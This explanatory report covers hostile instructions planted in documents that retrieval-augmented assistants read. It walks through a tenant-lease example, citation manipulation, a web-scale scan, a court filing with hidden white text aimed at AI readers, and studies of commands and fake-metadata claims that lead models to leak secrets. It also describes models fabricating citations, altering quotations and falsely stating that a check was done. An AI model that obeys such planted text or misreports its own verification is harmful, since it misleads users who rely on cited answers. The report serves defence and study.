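# Hostile instructions in retrieved documents and their effects on language model outputs

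## How a model answers from documents, and what can go wrong

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches documents for a question and places them in a language model's input, and the model answers from them. Search engines with a chat mode work this way, as do many assistants that answer from a company's files. The answer usually includes citations, and often quotations, so that readers can check it against the documents.

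Some of those documents come from strangers, who can plant text in a web page or an uploaded file to steer any model that later reads it. Such text is called a hostile instruction, and the research literature calls the technique indirect prompt injection. Attackers can use it to steal data or to make an assistant send an email that its user never asked for. This report covers a less visible harm, in which the model gives a wrong answer and the citations and quotations that should have exposed the error make the answer look well supported.

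### From a question to a cited answer

The name RAG comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). A language model holds much factual knowledge in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but it is hard to update that knowledge or show where a particular statement came from. Lewis and colleagues trained models that combined this internal memory with a searchable store of text, and the models set records on three question-answering tasks. Many current systems skip this training. At the core of the RAG pattern, as Willison (2025) describes it in *Anthropic’s new Citations API*, a program takes the question, finds passages that might be relevant and includes them in the text it gives the model.

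Suppose a letting company runs an assistant of this kind, and a tenant asks it how much notice she must give before moving out. A search program, the retriever, compares her question with the stored documents and returns the three that match best. The system gives each one a source identifier, a short label by which the answer can point to it:

- [S1] is her signed lease, which contains the sentence "The tenant must give 60 days' written notice".
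- [S2] is the building's handbook. It covers keys, cleaning and the return of the deposit, and has nothing on notice periods.
- [S3] is a guide to moving out, written by somebody outside the company.

The program now joins the company's standing instructions, the tenant's question and the three labelled documents into one long text, with only labels to separate the parts, and passes it to the model. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A good answer would be that she must give 60 days' written notice, followed by the quoted clause and the lease's identifier. The company's web page might then turn the identifier into a link.

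Willison argues for including direct quotations because the user can confirm that the words really came from the documents, which gives fairly robust protection against invented details. That protection depends on the user actually checking, though, and a tenant who sees a tidy quotation with a link beside it may well not open a twenty-page lease.

### Identifiers and quotation marks are ordinary text

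In the most common design, the model generates the identifier like any other word. *CiteShade* (Guo, 2026), a paper on attacks against citations, calls the citation marker "an ordinary decoded token" that the system maps to a source afterwards. Other designs return the identifiers in a separate field or add them in a second pass over the finished draft. Guo's point that nothing requires the marker to name the document that shaped the answer applies to all of these designs.

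A model can also put quotation marks around words it didn't copy from a source, though readers will assume it did. The program that displays the answer treats the marks as ordinary characters. An output may include an exactness label, which states that quoted text matches its source word for word. If the model wrote the label, the two texts may not have been compared. An identifier, quotation or label is evidence only after something outside the model has checked it.

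Models can misquote documents even without an attacker. Nieman Lab reported on a BBC study from early 2025 in which four AI assistants answered questions about the news with access to the BBC's website. Of the quotations they attributed to BBC articles, 13% were either altered or missing from the article. Those assistants are now out of date, but newer models can still depart from their source. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) tested models that draft education plans for individual pupils and quote the parents' concerns from an interview transcript. Only 46.9% of GPT-5.4's quotations and 40.6% of Gemini-3-Flash-Preview's appeared word for word in the transcript; ignoring punctuation raised both figures to 59.4%. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 95.0%. The test used only ten transcripts, and the instruction asked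 for the parent's own words without demanding an exact copy, so the results are a poor guide to which model is better, but they do show that a model can paraphrase where it is supposed to quote.

Citations are even less reliable. Guo, citing work from 2023 and 2025, puts citation correctness in long RAG answers at roughly 0.1 to 0.4 on open-domain benchmarks. Even without an attack, correctness is low partly because a sentence that blends several documents has no single source to cite. Attackers benefit from these errors because readers who are used to slightly wrong citations have less reason to suspect another.

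Some systems use software to insert quotations instead of relying on the model to reproduce them. *Citations*, Anthropic's documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes a system that first splits the supplied documents into sentences or other small blocks. The model then writes its citations in a standard format, and software converts them into locations in the documents and inserts the text found there. Anthropic guarantees that the citations contain valid pointers to the supplied documents. Willison connects this to deterministic quoting, an earlier pattern by Matt Yeung in which a program copies the quotations so that the model cannot change them.

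In the lease example, this would rule out a pointer to a document that the retriever never returned, and 60 days could not become 30 in the cited-text field. But a valid pointer can still lead to a sentence that is false or irrelevant to the claim. The model also still writes the rest of the answer freely, including any quotations there.

### An attacker with one document

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier research on such attacks had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that this assumption fails with retrieval, because a stranger's text enters the same input as the user's question and the operator's instructions. In their words, retrieval "blurs the line between *data* and *instructions*".

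The researchers tested the idea on applications they had built themselves and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which then ran on GPT-4. By planting instructions in a page that Bing Chat was reading, they got it to summarise search results wrongly and to slant its answers towards a chosen political outlook. Bing Chat's filters let through material inside a page that they blocked when a user typed it. These were demonstrations without success rates, and not all of them were strong. Planted text aimed at a code-completion tool, for example, lost much of its effect inside a larger program. The models tested are no longer in use, but the paper established that instructions planted in a page can change a model's answers.

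Later experiments have often given the attacker very little power, and Guo specifies the limits. The attacker controls exactly one document and can write anything in it. They cannot change the question, the model, the retriever or the operator's instructions, and they cannot edit, remove or reorder the other documents, at least one of which still supports the correct answer. They can use the system as any member of the public would and read its output. Someone who maintains a web page or uploads a file has roughly the same powers. Because these powers are modest, any successful attack is more worrying for whoever runs the system.

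In the lease example, the attacker wrote the guide, [S3]. The lease is still in the model's input with its 60-day clause intact. The guide contains a false sentence that gives the notice period as 30 days. It also contains a hostile instruction intended to make the assistant answer "30 days" and present the lease as the source. A tenant who believes this answer could owe another month's rent.

The false sentence and the hostile instruction are separate problems, and either can do harm alone. The US non-profit MITRE publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and its entry on RAG poisoning covers both, since planted content may include misleading information and may also include instructions to the model. Guo got models to credit wrong answers to trusted documents using planted text that contained no instructions. A filter that removed every hostile instruction from the guide would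 therefore still leave in the false statement that 30 days is enough.

### Five kinds of damage

The attack on the tenant's answer can have several outcomes, and a checker would have to look at different things to notice them.

| Damage | What the tenant reads | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | 30 days, citing a seventh document, [S7] | The retriever returned three documents; there is no seventh |
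| Misdirected citation | 30 days, citing the lease, [S1] | The lease is real, and requires 60 days |
| Altered quotation labelled exact | "The tenant must give 30 days' written notice", credited to the lease and marked as its exact wording | The lease has 60 where the quotation has 30 |
| False statement that a check was done | 30 days, with a note that the system compared the answer with the signed lease | No program or person made the comparison |
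| Faithful quotation of a false source | The guide's sentence about 30 days, copied correctly and credited to the guide, [S3] | The sentence itself is false |

A fabricated citation is the easiest of these to catch, at least when it is an identifier, because the system can check it against the documents it retrieved. A citation to a nonexistent named work, such as an invented housing statute, takes more effort to check. Comparing the quotation with its source can also catch an altered quotation, but the label discourages readers from doing so, which makes it worse than an ordinary misquotation.

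A misdirected citation has a valid identifier and points to a real document, so somebody has to read the source and judge whether it supports the claim. Even an accurate quotation may not support the claim it is attached to. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) studied medical answers backed by quotations, using a second model to judge claims whose quotations had already passed a word-for-word check. On a strict standard, the second model found support for 36.2% of the claim-and-quotation pairs from GPT-4.1-mini and 79.0% of those from GPT-5-mini. On a lenient standard the figures were 87.4% and 99.8%, so the results depend heavily on what counts as support. The hardest cases are probably those where the cited document is on the right subject. If the assistant had cited the handbook for its 30 days, a reader who only skimmed the handbook would have seen that it was about moving out and could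 have accepted the citation. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found models making the same mistake when checking legal citations, accepting cited pages that were on the right topic but did not state the point.

A false statement that a check was done differs from the rest because no document can confirm or refute it. It describes what the system did, so only the system's own records can show whether it is true. A model should therefore never be the one to announce that its answer has passed a check.

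The remaining case is an accurate quotation of a false source, which passes every mechanical test. The identifier points to a document that the retriever returned, the quotation matches exactly, and the source supports the claim. Comparing the answer with the guide cannot reveal the error, because the error is in the guide itself. The tenant needs some reason to trust her lease over an outsider's account of it, or at least a system that shows her that the two disagree.

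MITRE's ATLAS entry for citation manipulation (AML.T0067.000) lists three variants: the wrong citation, a made-up citation, and the right citation to data that the attacker supplied. These match the misdirected citation, the fabricated citation and the faithful quotation of a false source. (Guo's summary of the entry adds "authority bias", which is not in MITRE's text.) The entry does not list altered quotations or false claims of checking, so a builder who worked through only the three listed variants would miss them. Both fit under the entry's broader technique, which is manipulating parts of a response so that it appears trustworthy.

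### Failing closed

Any check on an answer needs a rule for what happens when the answer fails. The usual rule in computer security goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial on controlling access to stored information, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of their eight design principles, which they credited to E. Glaser, is fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". Under this rule, nobody gets access unless they meet a condition for it.

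Their argument is about what happens when the designer makes a mistake. A faulty rule for granting permission tends to refuse somebody who should have been let in, and that person complains, so the mistake is found quickly, whereas a faulty rule for keeping people out tends to let somebody in, and the mistake may go unnoticed.

In RAG, a system fails closed when it withholds output whenever a check fails or cannot run, and fails open when it releases the output anyway. For example, if a quotation checker crashes on a badly scanned lease, a program that blocks answers only when the checker reports a problem will let the answer through. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in its list of software weaknesses, describes failing open as falling back, after an error, to a less secure state than others available. It attributes this to a wish to "fail functional", which keeps the product running and support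 costs down. Its warning that administrators end up with a false sense of security applies in RAG to the reader instead.

Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about access to files, so applying their work to cited answers is an analogy, but an exactness label does behave much like a permission. The safe default is to have no label, and ordinary code adds one only after it has found the quoted words in the source. If the assistant produces the 30-day version of the tenant's clause, the code finds no match in the lease and the tenant never sees the quotation. The check will also block some correct answers. If a scanner read the lease's "60" as "6O", with a letter in place of the zero, the system would block an accurate quotation. The share of correct outputs that a check wrongly blocks is its false rejection rate.

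## Who can plant instructions, and where they have been found

In the lease example, two of the three documents came from the company's own files and a stranger wrote the third. Anyone building such a system has to ask who could have written or changed the text of each document in the collection. Neither a document's subject nor the reputation of the website it came from shows this.

### The ways in

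Anyone can publish a web page, but it does harm only if a search engine ranks it high enough for the system to fetch it and the model then uses its content. In *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025) studied how often models fetch and use outsiders' pages. They put 280 political questions about Japan and the United States to GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini Flash 2.0, all with web search on, and collected 4,200 answers. They sorted the cited sources by how hard it would be for an outsider to publish there.

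About 30% of the citations went to sites where anyone who registers can publish, such as Reddit, X or a personal blog. The official websites of political parties received 60–65% of citations in the Japanese answers but 25–45% in the American ones. The answers tended to follow the easy-to-publish sources less closely than the others, so an outsider who gets cited doesn't necessarily control the answer. The researchers planted nothing themselves, so the 30% figure measures exposure to attack. They studied only politics, using models that are now old.

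User-written posts are harder to classify because they appear on someone else's site. Microsoft (2026) warns that once an assistant treats a site as authoritative, it may also trust the comments and forum posts there. Job adverts and marketplace listings raise the same problem, since a customer wrote the text but the platform's name is at the top of the page.

People who upload files often have something to gain from how a model reads them. Job applicants routinely hide commands in their résumés, according to Alston & Bird, a US law firm. *In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines* (Ward, 2026) mentions academics who did the same in manuscripts. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) describes how a competitor can put a document into a patent applicant's file, because the US patent office lets third parties submit earlier publications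 relevant to someone else's application. In a lawsuit, too, each side has to read documents from an opponent who wants it to lose.

Fewer people can write to an internal wiki, but staff paste in text from suppliers and websites, so some of its content comes from outside. If the assistant also reads email, anyone who knows an address can add to the documents it reads. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, identifies workplace assistants with several data sources as targets, and adds that an attack may not need any input from the user. Bush and Gray give the example of EchoLeak, a 2025 case in which a malicious email reportedly caused Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak data from a company's connected services. A false statement about notice periods could also arrive this way.

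### What a scan of the web found

The best count of planted instructions on public web pages comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, April 2026), which searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). These addresses made up about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

The researchers began with 3,963 phrases typical of hostile instructions, which they took from earlier research and incident reports and expanded with variations in wording. A program searched every page for these phrases and found 27,860 matches. Searches of Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for servers, added 3,346, for a total of 31,206 candidates.

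Many of these matches were harmless, because tutorials and news stories about prompt injection contain the same phrases as an attack. The researchers grouped matches that shared a phrase, a position on the page and the surrounding text. They inspected 1,000 random groups to learn what harmless matches looked like, and gave closely similar cases the same label. For the rest, they opened representative pages in a browser, then checked any unresolved matches one by one. They counted a match as genuine if the text functioned as an instruction to a machine and didn't merely describe or quote one. They made an exception for HTTP headers, which are lines that a server sends with a page and that browsers don't display, and accepted every match found there.

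This left 15,387 confirmed instances, about half of the candidates. Nearly all the matches from Censys and Shodan were confirmed, but only 43% of those from Common Crawl were. Google ran a similar scan of Common Crawl and also found that most of the text a simple search turns up is benign, so screening documents by phrase alone is likely to produce many false alarms.

The confirmed instances had very mixed purposes. Some had more than one, so the figures below add up to more than 15,387.

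| Purpose of the planted text | Instances |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Forbidding the reuse of personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Getting an automated visitor to reveal that it is an AI | 3,096 |
| Overriding the model's task, with no clear further aim | 2,632 |
| Manipulating reputation, through promotion, forced praise or forced citation | 1,521 |
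| Stealing data | 13 |

Many of these instructions come from website owners trying to keep AI systems off their pages. In the Common Crawl data, site operators had planted 80.6% of the instances. Another 17.6% were in material that customers supply, such as job adverts, and 1.8% were in comments and other user posts. Attempts to force a citation, which matter most for cited answers, made up 542 instances on two hosts, nearly all copies of one template on a single site.

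Planted text is also rare overall. Khodayari and colleagues found it on 9,676 Common Crawl pages, about eight in every million. The true figure is higher, since the search could miss instructions in other languages, in images or in unfamiliar wording, and it couldn't reach pages behind a login or text that a site shows only to AI visitors. But just over half of the confirmed instances were in HTTP headers, which a RAG system that stores only the text of a page would never pass to its model.

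Planted text tends to stay on a page. Of the pages with planted text that also had an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained it then. A company that built its document collection last year may therefore still be storing planted text, even if it has since tightened its rules for new pages.

### Companies that want to be recommended

Microsoft's February 2026 report describes ordinary businesses that put a "Summarize with AI" button on their web pages. Clicking the button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled message, which contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. In several cases, the instruction was to remember the company specifically as a source to cite.

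Microsoft researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. One of the companies sold security products. Free tools for making the buttons were already available, marketed as a way to get cited in AI answers.

Unlike hostile instructions in retrieved documents, these prompts reach the assistant as if the user had typed them, so screening the documents would not stop them. If an assistant keeps a memory between conversations, its builder should treat that memory as another collection that outsiders can write to. Microsoft counted attempts but gives no success rate. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours people had reported earlier in its own Copilot no longer occurred.

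### The Connecticut court filing

The fullest public record of a hostile instruction in an opponent's court papers comes from *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a case in the Connecticut Superior Court. Matthew Elliott, who represented himself, sued the company over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. He asked for a default, a ruling against a party that fails to respond properly, and the clerk refused.

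On 24 July 2026 he filed a new motion for default. Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), written by the lawyer who brought the case to wider notice, describes tiny white text on the white page, under the heading and again at the end. The text was addressed to any AI model that might read the document, and was meant to make the model agree with the filing and treat the clerk's refusal as a mistake to correct. A second filing that day contained a shorter version.

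Judge Walter M. Spader Jr. was reading the case on paper when he noticed odd stretches of white space in the two filings and looked more closely. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) instead credits someone working for the court, but in both accounts a person spotted the gaps by eye. On 31 July the judge ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him specifically about concealed text. Elliott then hid a line of nonsense in another filing and, on the morning of the 4 August hearing, a greeting and a link to a video in two more. He told the court that he had been auditing its AI systems as a dutiful citizen and that the later messages were a joke.

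The judge did not find this credible. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes his decision of 6 August at length. He noted that the court does not use AI to review filings, so the hidden text had affected no ruling. "The wrong lies in the attempt," he wrote. He compared it to an *ex parte* communication, in which one side addresses the court without the other side knowing. Connecticut's AI rules, adopted only that June, require people to verify what an AI tool produces but do not cover tampering with what it reads, so he relied on the duty of candour and the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings.

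As a sanction, Elliott lost the right to file electronically and must now bring every document to the clerk's office on paper, but his case continues.

Spader found no American precedent and cited a May 2026 decision by a Brazilian labour court for support. Two lawyers had hidden text in a petition so that an AI system would challenge the petition only weakly. The court fined them 10% of the claim and referred them for discipline. Alston & Bird point out that an AI tool used by the court caught the text. Software can't be relied on to catch hidden instructions, though. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) mentions informal tests by lawyers in which some models flagged them and others did not.

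### What is common and what works

As far as anyone knows, Elliott's text never reached a model, so his case is evidence that people will try this, but not that it works. The same is true of most reports from outside the laboratory. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, still lists prompt injection as the top risk for language models.

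Khodayari and colleagues randomly selected 100 different planted instructions from those they had found and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page given in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate rose to 3.9% when the pages were reduced to plain text, which removes the signs that a passage was hidden, and to 8% for small models on plain text. This should worry builders of RAG systems, many of which store pages as plain text. Closed models, such as GPT, complied in 5 of 800 runs. In six runs, a model pointed out the planted instruction and still followed it.

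These rates describe the crude text that people have left on web pages, much of it meant to produce nonsense. None of the runs asked for a cited answer. Guo and others built more careful attacks for experiments, and these have worked on the models they tested, but there is little sign of such attacks on the open web so far. Google found mostly pranks and experiments by individual site owners, and no significant number of advanced attacks. It also found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025.

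A random web page is very unlikely to contain a hostile instruction, and an instruction copied from the web will usually fail. Neither fact helps much when an opponent, applicant or competitor has a reason to target a company and can write the text carefully. It makes more sense to plan around who could put text in a document than around how often attacks occur.

### Sorting a collection by who can write to it

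A builder can do this before choosing any defence:

1. List every route by which text enters the collection, including web crawls, uploads, email and automatic copying from other systems.
2. For each route, write down who can add or change text without anyone at the organisation approving it.
3. Place each document according to the least trusted person on that list. Four groups are usually enough: a few named staff, any member of staff, identifiable outsiders such as applicants or opposing parties, and anyone at all. If nobody knows who can write to a document, it goes in the last group.
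4. Split documents that have several authors. Comments should be separate from the article above them, and attachments from the wiki page that holds them.
5. Have ordinary code record the group next to the source identifier, and sort again whenever permissions change or the system fetches a new copy.

At the letting company, the building's handbook belongs in the first group if only the office manager can edit it. The guide to moving out belongs in the last group because nobody at the company knows who can change it. The lease's group depends on where the copy came from. A scan from the company's archive can go with the handbook, but a copy uploaded by the tenant belongs with the identifiable outsiders, since she would save a month's rent if the clause read 30 days.

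## How text in a document comes to act as an instruction

The letting company can record that a stranger wrote the guide to moving out, and its code can act on that record, but the model is not guaranteed to act on it, even if the record is in its input.

### One sequence of tokens

Chat models separate the parts of their input with role tags, which are special tokens that mark where the system message (the operator's rules), the user's message or a tool's output begins. Retrieved documents usually arrive as tool output or inside the user's message. The tags and the text still form one sequence, and the model only predicts the next token from it, repeatedly.

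In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares the problem to an earlier one with databases. In an SQL injection attack, somebody types a command into a web form and the database behind it runs the command. The fix was to send the program's command and the customer's text separately, so that the database never runs the text. Language models have no such separation. Training and markers can make a model less likely to follow instructions in a document, but David C thinks the problem may never be fully solved.

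Inside the model, each token becomes a list of numbers called a vector. The word "must" gets the same starting vector in the company's rules as in the stranger's guide. The model then mixes information between tokens through a process called attention, which scores how much one token should draw on another. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) gives the standard score for two tokens with vectors *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ, each containing *d* numbers:

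score = (*h*ᵢ · *h*ⱼ) / √*d*

This formula has no term for the origin of either token. Role tags alter the vectors of the text that follows them, so a model can learn to treat tagged text differently, but it does so only if trained to. The paper proposes giving every token one of four origin codes and adding that code to the token's vector before the first layer.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, tried to prove that no ordinary model can be completely safe. They imagine an ideal judge who sees one vector and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, when both are equally likely. The judge's lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when trusted and untrusted text produce the same vectors in the same proportions, and 1 when they never overlap. When TV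 is 0.98, the judge is still wrong 1% of the time.

Rules and documents share words, so their starting vectors overlap. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that vectors deeper in the model, which also reflect the surrounding text, overlap too. They say that no finite amount of training can cover every way of encoding the same message, and conclude that no defence inside the model can be perfect.

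The proof covers decisions such as refusing a request or calling a tool, and it doesn't predict how often attacks succeed. It also doesn't cover systems where something other than the model makes the decision. For example, if ordinary code decides whether to label a quotation as exact, planted text can fool the model without getting the label.

Models also misjudge the boundary between a document and the user's own words when nobody is attacking them. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) gave 20 models 300 editing tasks in which the user pasted text and typed a casual comment on the next line. Every model sometimes included the comment in the edited text, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. Markers around the pasted text reduced the rate from 19.0% to 2.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 32.0% to 11.7% for GPT-5.6-sol. When the researchers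 also told the models to leave out anything beyond the markers, both rates fell to zero. These results support marking documents clearly, but the comments were innocent, and an attacker would write text intended to cross that boundary.

Markers can't always show whether text is an instruction, because that depends partly on what the user asked for. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, give the example of an email asking when a company will release its next product. The question is information to report if the user wants a summary of the inbox, but a request to act on if the user wants the assistant to answer new emails. Answering it might break a company rule about confidentiality. A builder therefore can't just delete all requests from documents.

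### A ranking that models learn

Developers train models to prioritize some sources of instructions over others, an approach called the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's order, from highest to lowest priority, is system, developer, user, tool, so retrieved documents rank last when they arrive as tool output. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trains models to follow this order. Each exercise contains a high-priority rule, such as keeping a PIN secret, and a short program that tests whether a reply obeys it. A second model writes lower-priority messages to try to make the model being trained break the rule, and revises them when they fail. The model being trained earns a reward whenever it obeys the rule.

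This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks as they went, the score rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so roughly one attempt in eight still worked. Newer models may do better than GPT-5-Mini, which is old, but training a model to follow a ranking does not guarantee that it always will.

Models differ widely in how well they have learned to put the system message ahead of the user. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave eight models simple rules about format and wording, which every model followed at least 94% of the time when nothing conflicted. When the system message and the user asked for opposite things, the models followed the system message between 10% and 96% of the time, depending on the model. Three models followed an instruction less often when it came from the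 system message and the opposing one came from the user than when both came from the user.

In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) investigated why models treat text as an instruction by moving the same short instructions around the input of 14 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and scoring almost 1.9 million replies. In some tests, a rule at the start of the system message conflicted with a later instruction. Among replies that followed one of the two, 6–17% followed the system rule on Qwen 3 models and 12–42% on Qwen 3.5, compared with 63% and 76% on OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. OpenAI had trained its models to prioritize system messages, but they also use a different chat format, so training may not explain the whole gap.

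Order also mattered. When two conflicting instructions appeared in the same message, the models followed the first one 72–95% of the time, which should concern anyone whose system puts all its documents into one message. The models mentioned the conflict in fewer than 3% of these replies, so a user would rarely learn that the model had dropped an instruction. Laddha and colleagues used harmless one-line instructions about matters such as file formats and tested no closed commercial models.

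A model can also become less likely to follow a rule as more text separates it from a later, conflicting instruction. Kariyappa and Suh told Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English and later asked it for a reply in French. It kept to English 61.7% of the time when one unrelated exchange came between the two instructions, and never when there were eight. When the researchers asked the same model directly whether the instructions conflicted, it almost always answered correctly. Long documents between the operator's rules and the answer might have a similar effect, though the experiment used chat exchanges.

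### Measurements inside models

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) developed a way to measure which role a model assigns to a piece of text. They wrapped copies of ordinary web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags.

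They then wrapped messages from real users in tool tags, which is roughly how a hostile instruction in a web page reaches a model. In four open models, the classifier gave these messages an average probability of 76–88% of being user text and at most 20% of being tool output, so the way the text sounded had more influence than its label.

The same measurement, of how strongly a model registers a command as user text, also predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent upload a private file, Ye and colleagues kept the command fixed and varied the text around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the measurement was lowest and 70% when it was highest. They conclude that prompt injection works because models mistake who wrote the text.

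That is probably only part of the explanation. Kariyappa and Suh read the reasoning that models write before answering, and found cases where the model identified the rule, recognised that it had priority and still broke it. Most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on their safety tests were of this kind.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts with the user's message. A classifier using the model's internal activity just before the reply was 97% accurate at predicting which message it would follow, compared with 80% for a prediction based only on the type and wording of the conflict. Adjusting the internal activity, without changing the text, raised the rate at which the model followed the system message from 13% to 53% on four of the conflicts.

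### Commands, false credentials and false statements

A stranger who wants the tenant to read "30 days" can plant three kinds of text, separately or together.

| Planted text | What the guide might contain | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Open command | An instruction to answer "30 days" and credit the lease | The model does what a stranger tells it |
| Text posing as trusted metadata | A claim that the company has verified the guide | The model gives the guide an authority it lacks |
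| Plain false statement | A sentence giving the notice period as 30 days | The model repeats the error as fact |

Ranking instructions helps mainly against explicit commands. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, point out that the ranking can't establish whether a statement in a document is true, so a model could ignore the guide's command and still accept what the guide says about the lease. Filters that look for instructions have the same weakness.

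Kumar and Chopra measured the effect of claimed authority by asking eight models trivia questions, then asking again with a note that attributed a wrong answer to a verified source. The note overturned 45–88% of previously correct answers in every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro. Hedged notes had the least effect in all five open models.

In three of those models, removing one pattern from the model's internal activity reduced agreement with a false source by 64–78 percentage points. Removing the pattern associated with agreeing with users reduced it by 11 points at most. Training a model to stop flattering its users may therefore do little to reduce its trust in documents. The models already knew the trivia answers, but a model would not have learned one tenant's notice period in training, so only the lease can contradict the guide.

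A false statement can mislead a model without claiming authority. Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.5 on 500 multiple-choice questions, and it answered 85.4% correctly. When they added a sentence that named a wrong option as the answer, the model chose that option 72.4% of the time. Labelling the sentence as an instruction raised this rate to 95.6%, and labelling it as a reference raised it to 80.2%. Labelling it as an example lowered the rate to 11.4%.

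The example label also had the least effect in three other models. On arithmetic problems, which the models had to work out for themselves, the false sentence had almost no effect. Builders often put labels like these around retrieved documents to keep the input tidy, and may not realise that the choice of word can change how much the model relies on the text that follows.

### The metadata study

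In *Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation*, published in June 2026, Zhu tested text written to look like metadata. The study used a RAG system with rules against revealing passwords and similar secrets. One retrieved document contained a dummy secret, and the user asked for the exact line containing it or for help with it. The attacker could only write text in the document. Some versions of the document included an explicit command, while others included only claims about its official status, origin or permission to be quoted.

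The study measured how often the model disclosed all or part of the dummy secret. It did not test false exactness labels, so its results only suggest that planted metadata might produce those too.

Zhu tested six model settings, normally with 200 trials per condition. (A setting is a model together with the service and options used to run it.) Zhu compared each attack with a baseline that had the same model, task, document template and scoring rule, but no planted text. The table shows disclosure rates in the main comparison, averaged over the versions of each attack, and the rate for the most successful version.

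| Model setting | Average, metadata-like text | Average, commands | Highest, metadata-like text | Highest, commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.2% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Low | 5.0% | 13.25% | 14.0% | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.5% | 30.0% | 30.5% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 87.5% | 85.1% | 92.0% | 89.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.3% | 85.3% | 99.0% | 98.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 96.7% | 72.8% | 98.0% | 92.0% |

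Commands led to disclosures more often with DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini, while metadata-like text did so more often with the other four models. For GPT-5.5, the difference was two or three disclosures in 200 trials.

The very high rates can only be interpreted alongside the baselines. DeepSeek V4 Flash disclosed the secret nearly 60% of the time without planted text, and metadata-like text added about 30 percentage points. GLM-4.7 had a baseline of 99% in one of the other tests, so planted text could barely raise it. DeepSeek V4 Pro gives the clearest evidence because it never disclosed the secret without planted text.

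The meaning of the planted text mattered, not just its presence. In a further test on Qwen3.5-397B, claims of permission, authority or trust raised the rate from a baseline of 68.0% to between 83.5% and 91.5%, while a nonsense label produced 69.0%.

Another test placed a claim of authority in different parts of the input. DeepSeek V4 Pro disclosed the secret in 25.0% of trials when the claim came from the document and 15.0% when it came from the system. Gemini disclosed it in 87.0% of trials when the claim came from the system and in none when it came from the document. So Gemini could distinguish the two sources, at least in this test, while DeepSeek apparently could not. Neither model disclosed the secret when the document only quoted the claim.

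Zhu then tested several ways of presenting the documents to DeepSeek V4 Pro. The attacks succeeded in 20.7% of trials on average with the original layout, 13.2% with a general warning, and 4.0% when the documents were marked as untrusted. The most thorough layouts kept the system's own labels separate from the document text. One of these also told the model that nothing in a document, including any label or policy, could change the system's rules, and it reduced the rate to 0.2%. A similar layout with separate sections for trusted instructions and untrusted data reduced it to zero.

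In a comparison on the same model, separation reduced disclosure from 31.6% to 0.1% for commands and from 19.0% to 0.2% for metadata-like text. A general warning, by contrast, raised Qwen3.5-397B's average from 85.4% to 93.5%.

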